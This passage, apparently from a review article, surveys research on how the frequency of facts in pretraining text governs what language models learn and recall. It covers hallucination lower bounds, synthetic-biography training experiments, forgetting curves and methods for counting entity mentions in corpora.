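A good fit of this kind cannot show which mechanism produced the curve. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their data are consistent with the curve but do not rule out others. According to *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026), too few observations, too little capacity and unfinished training can all produce similar learning curves. Controlled training experiments are needed to tell these causes apart.

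### Facts that are harder to learn, and facts that help each other

One of Gu and colleagues' 70-million-parameter models, trained on text of which 40% was invented biographies, completed 17% of birth dates correctly, compared with 41% to 51% for each of the other attributes. Under the capacity argument, however, a birth date should be no harder to learn than an employer, because the number of possible answers cancels out. Part of the gap comes from the marking, because a model that has stored the month and year but not the day scores nothing. Gu and colleagues attribute the gap to the much larger number of possible dates. They also expect thresholds to differ between simple facts and more complex material such as scientific theories, so a mixed collection would show a gradual rise rather than a jump.

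Official statistics have a further disadvantage because they change. If the 680 statements of Luxembourg's fertility rate were spread evenly over twenty years, each annual figure would appear only 34 times, whereas statements of a country's capital all give the same answer.

The proofs also assume that no fact gives any information about another, but many facts follow patterns. Storing a pattern improves a model's predictions far more per bit than storing any single fact it covers, because the pattern helps with all of them. So a model should learn that people with Swedish-sounding names tend to come from Sweden long before it learns where a little-known Swede was born. It will then be right about most obscure people with such names, but wrong about those born elsewhere. One would therefore expect the guesses from names that Saynova and colleagues found.

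A rare fact can also be worth storing if it connects to other facts. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a model can combine rare examples it has memorised to handle new cases. A fact that is useful in such combinations reduces the loss on more examples than just those that state it, so the model should store it at a lower frequency than it would an isolated fact.

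### Facts that the text states once or never

Extra capacity cannot give a model a fact that is missing from its training text. The amount missing is hard to observe directly, but it can be estimated from the facts that appear exactly once.

A corpus might contain 1,000 randomly sampled statements of people's birthdays, 200 of which are about people who appear in no other statement. If someone removes one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining 999 do not mention its subject. A newly sampled statement differs only in being compared with 1,000 statements instead of 999, so the chance that it is about someone the corpus has never mentioned is also about 20%. This probability is called the *missing mass*, and 20% is its Good–Turing estimate.

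Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used the estimate to derive a minimum error rate for *calibrated* models, whose probabilities match how often things occur. If a weather forecaster is calibrated, it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration, because probabilities that are systematically too high or too low increase the loss.

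In the example, a calibrated model that generates statements about birthdays gives about 20% of its probability to birthdays that don't appear in its training text. For each person, 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong, and nothing in the training text indicates the right one, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to questions and to training text that sometimes answers "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%,

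error rate ≥ *s*₁ − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ.

Here *N* is the number of training examples, and *s*₁ is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by *N*. *E* is the smallest number of wrong answers for any question, and δ measures the model's miscalibration. For birthdays, *E* is 364. If *s*₁ is 20% and *N* is 100 million, the two middle terms are about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so the error rate is at least 18% minus δ. With only 10,000 examples, the third term alone is 90 points and the bound is useless. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can achieve an error rate close to *s*₁, so no proof under the same conditions could raise the minimum by much.

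The bound requires arbitrary facts, with no pattern linking one answer to another. It also requires that the training text contain no errors, that each answer have only one wording, and that users ask about each subject in proportion to how often it appears in the training data. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the text is faulty or wordings vary. Patterns can reduce errors, because a model can use them to guess facts it has never seen. A test that asks equally often about every country does not meet the last condition. It gives more weight to rarely mentioned countries, so the model's error rate on it could be well above the bound.

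The bound does not explain errors on facts that appear repeatedly. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to get these wrong. Their example is references to published articles. Models have often invented references, although most articles appear in several places. They suggest limited capacity as one possible cause. Limited capacity would also explain errors about Luxembourg's fertility rate, with its hypothetical 680 statements, while the missing-mass argument would explain errors about the birthday of a village mayor who appears in one local report or none.

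More text of the same kind does not change which facts lie above the capacity threshold, but it slowly reduces the missing mass. If frequencies follow the power law with exponent 1.283, ten times as much text would cut the share of facts seen only once from 20% to about 12%.

### Declining to answer

False answers are still avoidable. Kalai and colleagues stress that their bound applies to base models, which have only been pretrained. They describe a simple program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". This program makes no false statements, but it predicts ordinary text poorly and its probabilities are not calibrated to that text. Later training can make a language model behave more like this program by teaching it to decline when it is unsure.

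A model that declines to answer a question avoids giving a false answer, but the user still doesn't get the fact. If the training corpus leaves out more facts about Malawi than about France, even a model that declines every question it would get wrong will answer fewer questions about Malawi.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that, under similar assumptions, almost any model that makes statements absent from its training text will make some false ones, even if it is not calibrated. However, they define a fact as any statement that the source of the training text could produce, so a model trained on Wikipedia would count as wrong if it worked out something true that is not in Wikipedia. The proof therefore applies to guesses made without evidence, and has little bearing on conclusions a model reaches by reasoning from stored facts. Das and Srivastava add that feedback on a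 model's output may reduce errors even if the model continues to make new statements.

### Why rare examples are worth memorising

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) shows why ignoring rare facts altogether would lead to more errors, even though each fact brings little benefit. Feldman studied classification, in which a learner assigns labels to examples, and assumed no limit on capacity. An example that appears once in a dataset of size *n* may come from a group with a frequency of around 1/*n*, which is likely to turn up again, or from a group so rare that it probably never will. The learner cannot tell which, so it has to memorise both kinds to get close to the lowest possible error.

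Feldman works through a case with 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 kinds of item whose frequencies follow Zipf's law. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind. A learner that fails to fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable rate, which is around 15% with ten equally common labels. Later studies support the theory for images and language, but it is unclear how closely such settings resemble typical datasets, according to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025).

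The theory also predicts that errors rise most for the least frequent groups when developers restrict memorisation, either by compressing a model to save memory or by training it to protect privacy. Feldman cites earlier experiments that showed this pattern. If language models behave the same way, compressing one should remove more of its knowledge about Luxembourg than about China.

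## Training experiments that control how often a fact appears

Luxembourg and China differ in more than how often they are mentioned. To isolate the effect of frequency, researchers need to control how often each fact appears in the training data, which is simplest when they make up the facts.

### Invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained language models from scratch on biographies of invented people. A program gives each person a name and draws a birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer at random from fixed lists. A sixth attribute, the city where the person works, follows from the employer. The program writes a six-sentence biography, choosing among 50 wordings for each sentence and shuffling the sentences, so the same text almost never appears twice. Each biography exposes the model once to each of that person's facts.

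An invented name gives no clue to the right answer, even if it sounds typical of a particular country. With 200 possible birth cities, a model that has not learned a person's birthplace will be right about one time in 200. Any higher score must come from what the model learned from the training text.

The method also isolates the effect of frequency. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, put invented people into nine groups, whose members appeared 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 times. Because the names and attributes were random, the groups differed systematically only in exposure. If a model knows more about the last group than the first, exposure is the cause.

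### How much fits in a model

Allen-Zhu and Li measured knowledge in bits. One person's attributes total 47.6 bits, including 7.6 for the birth city, which is drawn from a list of 200. A model has stored all 7.6 bits if it gives the correct city a probability of 100%, none if it gives all 200 cities the same probability, and an amount in between if its probability for the correct city falls between those two levels. The researchers added up the stored bits, including those that record which names exist, and divided the total by the number of parameters.

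After 1,000 exposures to each person, models with a slightly modernised GPT-2 design stored up to about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. This held for models with 1 million to 500 million parameters, whether deep or shallow, and for populations of 10,000 to 10 million people. At that rate, a model with 100 million parameters can store facts about nearly 4 million people. After 100 exposures, the maximum was about 1 bit per parameter.

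The models could also use what they had stored. Allen-Zhu and Li trained them to answer questions about half of the people, then asked about the other half. The models answered most of these questions correctly, with a noticeable shortfall only when they were at full capacity. When every person had a single biography, repeated in the same words, models stored nearly as many bits. But earlier work by the same researchers had found that models trained on such text could answer almost no questions about it, so even a thousand repetitions of a sentence can leave a model unable to use the fact it has stored.

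By this measure, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the factual content of English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. But the 14-billion-bit figure assumes that the model sees every fact about 1,000 times and has nothing else to learn. The 100-exposure version is closer to the case of a moderately rare fact, and a later paper in the series, *Physics of Language Models* (2025), still uses it to compare network designs.

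### Competition from other text

Allen-Zhu and Li also tested what happens when a model has other things to learn. They mixed junk biographies in with the useful ones, so that seven of every eight tokens were junk. The junk biographies came from a pool of 100 million other invented people, so large that most of them never appeared in training and hardly any appeared twice. The training run was eight times as long, so the model still saw each useful biography 100 times, but it stored only about one-twentieth as much about the people in them as it had without the junk.

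Updates from the junk data, which describes people who never come up again, disturb what the model has begun to learn. A perfect learner would have ignored those people and lost nothing. More exposures made up for most of the loss. With junk, the model stored about a third as much after 300 exposures as it did after 100 exposures without junk, and after 1,000 exposures it was within a factor of 1.3 of that junk-free amount.

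In one variation of this experiment, the junk text described the same 1,000 people again and again. It did not crowd out rare facts, presumably because the model soon learned about those people and had little left to adjust. By analogy, the millionth page about the Mona Lisa may not reduce what a model learns about an obscure painting, whereas millions of pages of unrelated particulars, such as product serial numbers, may reduce it a lot.

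In the other variation, Allen-Zhu and Li put the same special token at the start of every useful biography. The model was given no explanation of the token. The loss in stored knowledge at 100 exposures shrank from twentyfold to twofold, and at 300 exposures the model stored as much as the model trained without junk had at 100. The researchers compare adding the token to putting "wikipedia.org" in front of every paragraph from Wikipedia.

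### Sudden transitions

Unlike random junk, web text contains information worth storing, so Gu and colleagues mixed biographies of 320,000 invented people with pages from FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of the FineWeb corpus. They trained models with 70 million parameters on 32 billion tokens, varying only the share of the text made up of biographies. The table gives averages over three runs. The middle column is calculated from their statement that, at a share of 20%, each biography appeared about 3,000 times in 512 billion tokens.

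| Share of biographies | Tokens of text per appearance of each biography | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 340 million | 0.4% |
| 20% | 170 million | 0.4% |
| 25% | 140 million | 0.8% |
| 30% | 110 million | 7.3% |
| 35% | 100 million | 27.5% |
| 40% | 85 million | 40.4% |
| 45% | 75 million | 58.1% |

A score of 0.4% is about what random guessing would give. Doubling the share from 10% to 20% made no difference, but raising it from 25% to 45% increased the score from almost zero to more than 50%. Similarly, when Gu and colleagues held the share constant and increased the number of parameters from 14 million, accuracy stayed near zero until the model passed a critical size, then rose quickly to over 60%. The critical size was larger when the share was smaller, as expected from the capacity argument in the previous section.

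Gu and colleagues tested whether longer training would help by extending the run with a 20% share to 512 billion tokens, sixteen times the original length. Accuracy was still near zero after each biography had appeared about 3,000 times. In the shorter run with a 45% share, accuracy had reached 58% after about 420 appearances.

The model had more than enough room for the facts it failed to learn. At 2 bits per parameter, it could hold 140 million bits, and 320,000 people at about 47 bits each need only 15 million. The facts were left out because using the same capacity for web text reduced the training loss more. This probably also explains why more exposures helped when the facts were mixed with junk but not here. The junk people never came up again, so storing them brought no benefit, whereas the patterns of ordinary English keep recurring and remain useful for prediction.

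The number of exposures therefore means little without the total amount of training text. Lu and Zhang added biographies of 20,000 people to web text, for a total of a billion tokens, and trained a model with about 40 million parameters. It rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer, and its recall rose as exposures increased from about 10 to 100. Gu and colleagues' small model failed at a much higher count, 3,000 exposures, but at roughly the same frequency. Eight exposures in a billion tokens is one per 125 million, and 3,000 in 512 billion is one per 170 million.

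Lu and Zhang were mainly interested in training with lower-precision arithmetic, which represents numbers with 4 bits instead of 16. On the web mixture, the 4-bit model needed about 1.5 times as many exposures as the 16-bit model to reach the same recall, although its average loss was only 2% higher. Average loss is a poor measure of how well a model knows rare facts, because most tokens come from frequent material. A developer who checks only the loss could make a model worse at recalling rare facts without noticing.

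### Measuring the threshold

Gu and colleagues tested the predicted power law for the threshold frequency by dividing 10,000 invented people into 100 groups whose frequencies followed a steep power law. For models of several sizes, they went down the groups from the most frequent and noted where accuracy first fell below 80%. The measured exponent was 1.152, compared with the predicted 1.283. This means a model ten times as large could learn facts roughly 14 times as rare, rather than the predicted 19 times.

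The agreement is reasonably good, given that the prediction came from a separate measurement of loss and not from the biographies. But it is based on small models and a single choice of cut-off.

To study real facts, Gu and colleagues used PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions built from Wikidata, with Wikipedia page views as a substitute for frequency. For each model, they looked for the lowest popularity above which it answered at least 60% of questions correctly. Within each of three model families, Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2, this threshold generally fell as model size increased, following a straight line on logarithmic axes. The slopes differed between families, which may reflect differences in design and training text.

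The relationship is loose. Gu and colleagues fitted a line to 30 models and used it to estimate GPT-4's undisclosed size at 514 billion parameters, with a 95% interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion. Part of the scatter may come from using page views as a proxy. The PopQA result supports the claim that larger models know more rare facts, but it is too imprecise to confirm a particular exponent.

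### Learning and forgetting between exposures

Most of these experiments measure a model at the end of training. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tracked how models learned and forgot facts during training. They had GPT-4 write 120 passages about fictional entities, such as a government of Mars, and added them to the data while continuing to pretrain OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. One set of passages appeared ten times in the same words, another ten times in different words, and a third only once. Repetitions of a passage were 100 training steps, or about 420 million tokens, apart.

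After each appearance of a passage, the model gave a higher probability to the right words in test sentences about it. The probability then fell as training continued on other text, but usually not all the way back, so the gains from repeated appearances added up. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each appearance than the smaller one. A model that had already trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more from each appearance than one that had trained on 170 billion.

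Forgetting slowed with time. The 7-billion-parameter model lost roughly another fifth to a quarter of the original gain with each tenfold increase in the number of training steps since the fact last appeared. Repeating a fact in identical wording produced a bigger immediate gain than rewording it, but the model lost that gain faster, and both methods ended up at a similar level.

Chang and colleagues extrapolated the forgetting and estimated that a model would typically lose all it had gained from seeing a fact 100 billion tokens or more after the fact last appeared. They suggest that a model never learns a fact whose appearances are further apart than some such limit, however long the training lasts. This is a hypothesis, since they measured forgetting over only about 6 billion tokens.

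These results can be roughly compared with Gu and colleagues'. Their 70-million-parameter model began to learn at about one appearance per 100 million tokens, and their 410-million-parameter model at about one per 400 million. Extrapolating to 7 billion parameters with the measured exponent gives one appearance per 10 to 20 billion tokens, or 50 to 100 per trillion. Chang and colleagues' limit of 100 billion tokens corresponds to 10 per trillion. Their figure should be lower because it marks the point at which every trace of an exposure disappears, and a model needs more than a trace to answer correctly.

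The two groups disagree about the effect of batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each adjustment of its weights. When Chang and colleagues used batches one-sixteenth the size, their estimated limit dropped to around 3 billion tokens. Gu and colleagues varied batch size fourfold and found little effect. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, the model also learned more from each appearance of a fact when batches were smaller, so faster learning may offset faster forgetting as long as the fact keeps appearing.

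*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) adjusted during training how often four of the fictional texts appeared, until the model had learned them, rather than fixing the number of appearances and measuring the result. This worked, although the measure of how well the model knew a text varied a great deal from one check to the next.

Models also gain and lose real facts during training. *LMEnt* (2025) tested a 1-billion-parameter model on PopQA every 20,000 training steps. The model forgot roughly 5% of the facts that had more than 1,000 relevant passages in the preceding stretch of text, and newly learned 8% of those with one to ten. It may have guessed some of the rare facts from names. But a model can evidently lose even a frequent fact during training, so what a single saved version knows depends slightly on when it was saved.

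### The delay before recall

A model has to learn how to look up facts about people before it can learn many of those facts. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) followed this process in a 44-million-parameter model trained on invented biographies. The model first learned which answers were common overall, for instance that a birthplace is one of 800 cities. Its performance then stopped improving for a long time, although it kept seeing the same people. It began to connect individuals with their attributes only after this plateau, whose length grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

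During the plateau, the network was developing the connections that carry information from a person's name to the position where the network predicts the answer. Zucchet and colleagues tested this by training a new model with the attention patterns of an already trained one, which set how much each earlier word counts at each position. The new model learned without a plateau.

Unequal frequencies shortened the plateau. When some people appeared much more often than others, the model learned the lookup mechanism from them sooner and could then apply it to everyone. The plateau was shortest when frequency was inversely proportional to rank raised to a power between 0.6 and 0.8, which is less unequal than the simplest form of Zipf's law. After the plateau, inequality slowed learning because the rarest people appeared too seldom. The best fixed distribution was therefore more unequal when training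 was short or the population was large. Training on a small group first and then on everyone equally worked even better.

Frequent entities take up space that rare ones could use, but they also help a model learn. If a corpus mentioned every country the same small number of times, a briefly trained model might know less about all of them. This benefit is limited to the start of training, however, and Zucchet and colleagues observed it on a single task. Whether it matters in a training run of trillions of tokens is unknown.

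As soon as the model began to learn about the people in its training text, it also started giving overconfident wrong answers about people it had never seen. Later training on new people damaged its knowledge of the earlier ones within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones.

### Editing real documents

*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models learn real facts in the same way as invented ones. The researchers changed the training text of OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They identified facts, such as the capital of France, that a model got wrong at one saved point in training and right at the next. They then went back to the earlier point, replaced some of the documents the model had seen next, and repeated that stretch of training.

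The smaller change removed only documents that mentioned both entities in a fact. This affected 0.5 to 4.7% of documents and lowered accuracy on the targeted facts, but accuracy remained 31 to 67 percentage points above the score from always choosing the most common answer. The larger change removed every document that mentioned either entity, which was 17 to 44% of the text, and the models then failed to learn the facts at all. When documents that mentioned both entities were moved forward from a later stretch, the models learned the facts earlier. Accuracy on other facts barely changed in any of these tests, so the edits mainly affected the targeted facts.

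Relevant documents therefore cause only part of the learning. Nadkarni and colleagues suggest that a model may also draw on text from before the edited stretch, or connect two entities through a third. Their search matched exact names, so it would also have missed documents that called one of the entities by another name. Only a fraction of the documents that mention both entities state the fact. These are reasons for caution about counts of relevant documents, the usual measure of exposure in studies of real corpora.

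For questions that can't be reduced to a pair of entities, Nadkarni and colleagues used search software to pick which documents to remove. With those documents removed, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 85% to 47% on MMLU exam questions it had just learned. Always choosing the most common answer would score 27%.

All these edits fell within roughly the first 3,000 training steps, when models pick up the facts they learn most easily. The edits show that the presence of documents matters for real facts, but they do not test rare facts, which may appear in only a handful of documents in the whole corpus.

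### The distance from invented people to real entities

Allen-Zhu and Li's largest models had half a billion parameters. Gu and colleagues found sudden transitions in models with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters as well, but with only 10,000 to 20,000 invented people and at most 2 billion tokens of training. They lacked the resources to repeat most of their runs. *ContinuousBench* (2026) reports the same general pattern for models with 4 billion parameters, which failed to recover facts stated once and learned news facts sooner and better when more documents supported them. No published experiment of this kind uses a model close to the size of a frontier model, so the threshold for frontier models has to be extrapolated.

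Invented biographies also differ from real text in that every statement is complete and true, every attribute is independent of the others, and all facts of one type are equally difficult. Real text leaves out names, contradicts itself and goes out of date, which should raise the number of statements a model needs to learn a fact. But it also contains patterns and connections between facts, which should lower that number. The net effect could differ between attributes.

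Another difference is that invented people all start out unknown, while a model already has some knowledge of a real entity before it is trained on a new fact about it. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) examined models that continued training on documents with updated facts. The strongest predictor of whether a model learned an update was how often the original corpus had mentioned the entity. Models typically learned updates about frequently mentioned entities but later lost them, and they learned little or nothing about rare ones. These frequencies were not randomly assigned, so the rare entities may have been harder to learn about for other reasons. But if earlier exposure is the cause, a hundred new statements of each country's fertility rate would teach a model more about France than about Malawi.

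## Counting mentions in the training text and testing the model

Experiments with invented people show that exposure affects what small models know. Researchers test whether larger models' knowledge of real entities follows the same pattern by counting how often an open corpus covers a fact and then asking a model trained on that corpus about it.

### Matching questions to documents

Kandpal and colleagues used an entity linker, software that finds names in a document and matches each one to an entry in a reference database, so that "Dante" and "Dante Alighieri" count as the same poet. For each entity, they obtained a list of the documents that mention it. Processing 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

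The researchers counted the relevant documents for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" by comparing the list of documents that mention Dante with the list for Florence. If Dante appeared in documents 3, 10 and 348, and Florence in documents 3, 7 and 348, the question would have two relevant documents, 3 and 348.

When a question names several entities, the procedure uses the one that appears most often alongside the answer, which can inflate the count. For example, one TriviaQA question asks which New York building William Van Alen designed. The entity mentioned most often with the answer, the Chrysler Building, is probably New York, so a travel guide that mentions both would count as relevant even if it never names the architect.

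The researchers checked the method by reading, for each of 300 questions, one randomly chosen document that it had counted as relevant. About 60% of these documents had relevant information, but only 33% had enough to answer the question. A question with ten counted documents therefore has, on average, about three that answer it.

### How accuracy rises with the count

The best-known result is for BLOOM-176B, a 2022 model with 176 billion parameters. Its accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 25% for questions with about 10 relevant documents to more than 55% for those with about 10,000, or roughly 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase. The same pattern appeared in the GPT-Neo models, which were trained on a different corpus, and on a second set of questions, Natural Questions. On TriviaQA questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, BLOOM-176B was over four times as accurate as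 the version with 560 million parameters.

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare facts are simply harder, using questions from Natural Questions that five people had answered. They marked each person's answer against the other four. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, while models were least accurate on them, so the rare questions were not especially confusing or ambiguous. But these people had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, so the comparison does not measure how hard the facts would be to remember.

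A retraining experiment gave more direct evidence that the documents matter. The researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on the C4 corpus. They chose 100 TriviaQA questions from each tenfold band of frequency, deleted all the relevant documents for those questions, and trained a second model from scratch on what was left. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. There was little difference on questions that had few, because the first model had already done badly on them.

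The deletions cut the corpus by about 30%, so the second model also trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse overall. Deleting a document also removes any other information it contains about the two entities. The experiment supports a causal link for common facts, but it cannot show how much a few documents help a model learn a rare one.

### The forecast of enormous models

Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to answer questions about rare facts well. For questions in Natural Questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, they extended the straight line relating BLOOM's accuracy to the logarithm of its size. By this estimate, a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters, nearly six million times as many as BLOOM-176B, to match people or a strong system trained specifically to answer questions. The paper's introduction gives a figure a thousand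 times lower, 10¹⁵, so the original forecast was itself uncertain.

The straight line has held up well for questions of mixed difficulty. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* tested 93 models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on about 1,300 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score, and size explained 91% of the variation in scores. In a similar analysis of 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer models scored no better than older ones of the same size, within the margin of error. Better training methods have evidently done little to increase the number of these facts that a model of a given size stores.

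Within a single level of obscurity, however, the relationship between model size and accuracy is closer to an S-shaped curve. Accuracy stays low until models reach a certain size, then climbs steeply and levels off. The average gains among the 93 models fit this pattern.

| Level of obscurity | Percentage points gained per tenfold increase in model size |
|---|---|
| 1 (best known) | 7 |
| 2 | 14 |
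| 3 | 28 |
| 4 | 30 |
| 5 | 22 |
| 6 | 8 |
| 7 (most obscure) | 2 |

Gains are small at level 1 because most models already know those facts, and at level 7 because hardly any do. Extending a straight line from the level 7 results would give absurd forecasts, since at 2.2 points per tenfold increase in size, a gain of 50 points would require a model about 10²³ times as large. The BLOOM models may also have been at a stage where gains on rare facts are still small, in which case the straight line through their results greatly overstated the size required. However, the pattern in the table is partly a result of the study's method, which assigned questions to levels according to which of six reference models could answer them.

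The strongest closed models in the study did much better on obscure facts than most open ones. At level 6, GPT-5.5 scored 67%. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest open model, scored 16.5%, or 46% when it generated intermediate text before answering. At level 7, the best models scored only 22 to 28%, and some of their correct answers were probably lucky guesses.

Smith and colleagues' test of academic references also suggests that the original forecast was too high, but that the rarest facts remain out of reach. On a scale from 0 to 1, DeepSeek V4 Pro's references scored 0.90 on climate change (about 1.2 million scholarly works) and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas (32 works). According to their fitted curve, a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the second topic. (The rounded coefficients in the paper give about 33 trillion.) That is 30 times the size of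 DeepSeek V4 Pro, but 20,000 times smaller than the original forecast of 10¹⁸ parameters. Because the two forecasts concern different kinds of question, they can only be compared by order of magnitude.

In the same data, larger models recalled rarer facts. The median citation count of the references recalled correctly was 2,419 for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for the version with 405 billion parameters.

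### Page views in place of counts

*When Not to Trust Language Models* introduced PopQA, the question set that Gu and colleagues used to test their threshold on real facts. PopQA relies on page views partly because counting entities in a corpus takes a lot of computation. To build it, the researchers sampled facts of 16 types from Wikidata, such as a person's occupation or a film's director, and turned each into a question with a fixed template. They recorded monthly page views for the entity in the question, not the one in the answer, because they wanted to predict from the question alone whether a model could be trusted to answer without searching.

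Models generally answered questions about more popular entities more accurately. The correlation between the logarithm of page views and a correct answer ranged from about 0.1 for a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters to about 0.4 for the strongest GPT-3 model. The relationship was weaker for attributes that a model can easily guess.

On the 4,000 least popular questions, accuracy barely rose with model size. A model with 6 billion parameters scored 15%, one with 20 billion scored 16%, and the strongest GPT-3 model scored 19%. The researchers concluded that larger models mainly learn more about popular entities, whereas Kandpal and colleagues had found that size also helped with rare facts. An S-shaped curve can account for both results if most of PopQA's least popular facts were still too rare for any of the tested models to learn.

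### How well page views track exposure

Mozafari and colleagues found rank correlations between page views and exposure of 0.76 overall and 0.10 among the rarest entities. These are averages over five types of entity, which differ considerably.

| Type of entity | All entities | 200 rarest | 200 most common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.83 | −0.02 | 0.70 |
| People | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| Organisations | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
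| Works of art | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Products | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.34 |

Page views are a fairly good guide to which well-known places a corpus mentions most, but they are a poor guide for well-known organisations and useless for obscure people. A study that uses page views to rank large companies by exposure will put many of them in the wrong order.

Some of the mismatch comes from errors in the counts. The researchers searched for each entity's name and aliases, after using GPT-4.1 to remove ambiguous aliases such as "us" for the United States. They may have missed mentions that used a shared surname or a pronoun. An error of a few dozen mentions has little effect on a famous person's rank but can greatly change an obscure person's.

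Other substitutes can be worse, such as the number of Wikidata statements that involve an entity. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) found that this number had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with the entity's mentions in Dolma, an 11-terabyte open corpus. An entity often has many Wikidata statements because a volunteer imported a catalogue, and it may still appear in little prose.

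Mozafari and colleagues also prompted two OLMo models to estimate popularity. In one version, a model gave each entity a score from 0 to 1,000. In the other, it chose the more popular of two entities, and the researchers combined the choices into a ranking. The paired choices worked better. For the model with 32 billion parameters, the ranking had a correlation of 0.80 with exposure, slightly higher than the 0.76 for page views. Among the rarest entities, the correlation was 0.31, compared with 0.10 for page views.

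The researchers conclude that models' judgements of popularity come mainly from the training text. The evidence for this is incomplete because they report correlations only with exposure. Testing whether the models follow exposure more closely than public attention would also require knowing how well their judgements match page views. The results do suggest that when a corpus is closed, a model's choices between pairs of entities may be a better guide than page views to how much the corpus covers obscure ones.

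### Mentions that a search misses or miscounts

Searching for a name finds many of the wrong documents and misses some of the right ones. "Buffalo" can mean a city, an American football team or an animal, and an article about the team may call it "the Bills" or "the team". *LMEnt* tried to solve this by labelling mentions of entities in English Wikipedia, a corpus of 3.6 billion tokens. It combined links added by Wikipedia's editors, an entity linker, and software that works out what pronouns and descriptions refer to. This produced 400 million labelled mentions of more than 7 million entities.

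The researchers then used the labels to find passages about 1,000 entities and had another language model judge whether each passage mentioned the entity. At least 97% of the passages found with the labels did. When they searched for the entity's standard name instead, this share fell to 84% as they retrieved more passages. When they also searched for its aliases and ignored capital letters, it fell to 27%. Adding aliases is a common way to find more mentions, but here it brought in many false matches.

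With more accurate counts, the researchers could test whether page views or exposure better predicted what a model knows. They trained models on the labelled text and tested them on PopQA. The number of passages that mentioned both the question's entity and the answer predicted accuracy better than page views did. It also predicted accuracy better than counts of either one alone, which supports Kandpal and colleagues' choice of measure. The largest model, with 1 billion parameters, answered 66% of the questions whose entity and answer often appeared together, but only 7.4% of all questions. The researchers found a similar pattern in models trained on broader collections of text.

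Even a correctly matched document may not state the fact. It can mention Dante and Florence because it describes a statue of him there. Requiring both names in the same sentence, as *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) does, helps because a sentence that names both the Boeing 747 and Boeing is more likely to say who made the aircraft than a long article that mentions them pages apart. However, this stricter rule misses a biography that names Dante in one sentence and says "he was born in Florence" in the next.

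Counting whole documents also slightly overstates how often two names appear together in the text a model processes. Training software cuts long documents into pieces, so two names in one document can end up in different pieces. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) found about 6% fewer pairs of names when they counted within these pieces instead of whole documents. This error is small compared with the error from counting the two-thirds of relevant documents that do not contain a full answer.

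Duplicates are a more serious problem. Fifty copies of one press release add as much to the count as fifty independent articles, although Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments suggest that a model learns far less usable knowledge from the copies.

The way a text refers to an entity may matter too. Among *LMEnt*'s facts with more than 1,000 relevant passages, those the model got right had a higher share of passages that named both entities instead of using a pronoun or a description. The rarest facts showed no such difference, since all their passages named both entities. This is only a correlation, and the researchers suggest testing for a causal effect by replacing pronouns with names and training the model again.

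Random errors in a count make the link between exposure and accuracy look weaker than it is, so the true link is probably stronger than it appears in the published curves. Systematic errors are harder to correct. For example, if an entity linker recognises British names more reliably than Nigerian ones, a study will underestimate how much text its corpus contains about Nigerians.

### Facts that depend on the name in the question

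Most of these tests refer to each entity by a single name, usually the title of its Wikipedia article. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* also used alternative names that Wikipedia redirects to its articles. The researchers asked 13 models about each of 14,672 facts, using the entity's standard name and at least one alternative.

In a pilot with Pythia-12B, a model with 12 billion parameters, using a different name for the same subject changed whether the answer was right in 24% of cases. The model correctly answered that David Guetta was a DJ, but under his pseudonym Jack Back it answered that he was an actor. Sometimes the alternative name worked better. The model answered that José García Castro played baseball, but correctly answered soccer when the question used the name Pepillo II. Across the 13 models, differences in spelling and punctuation had little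 effect, while abbreviations and entirely different names had much more.

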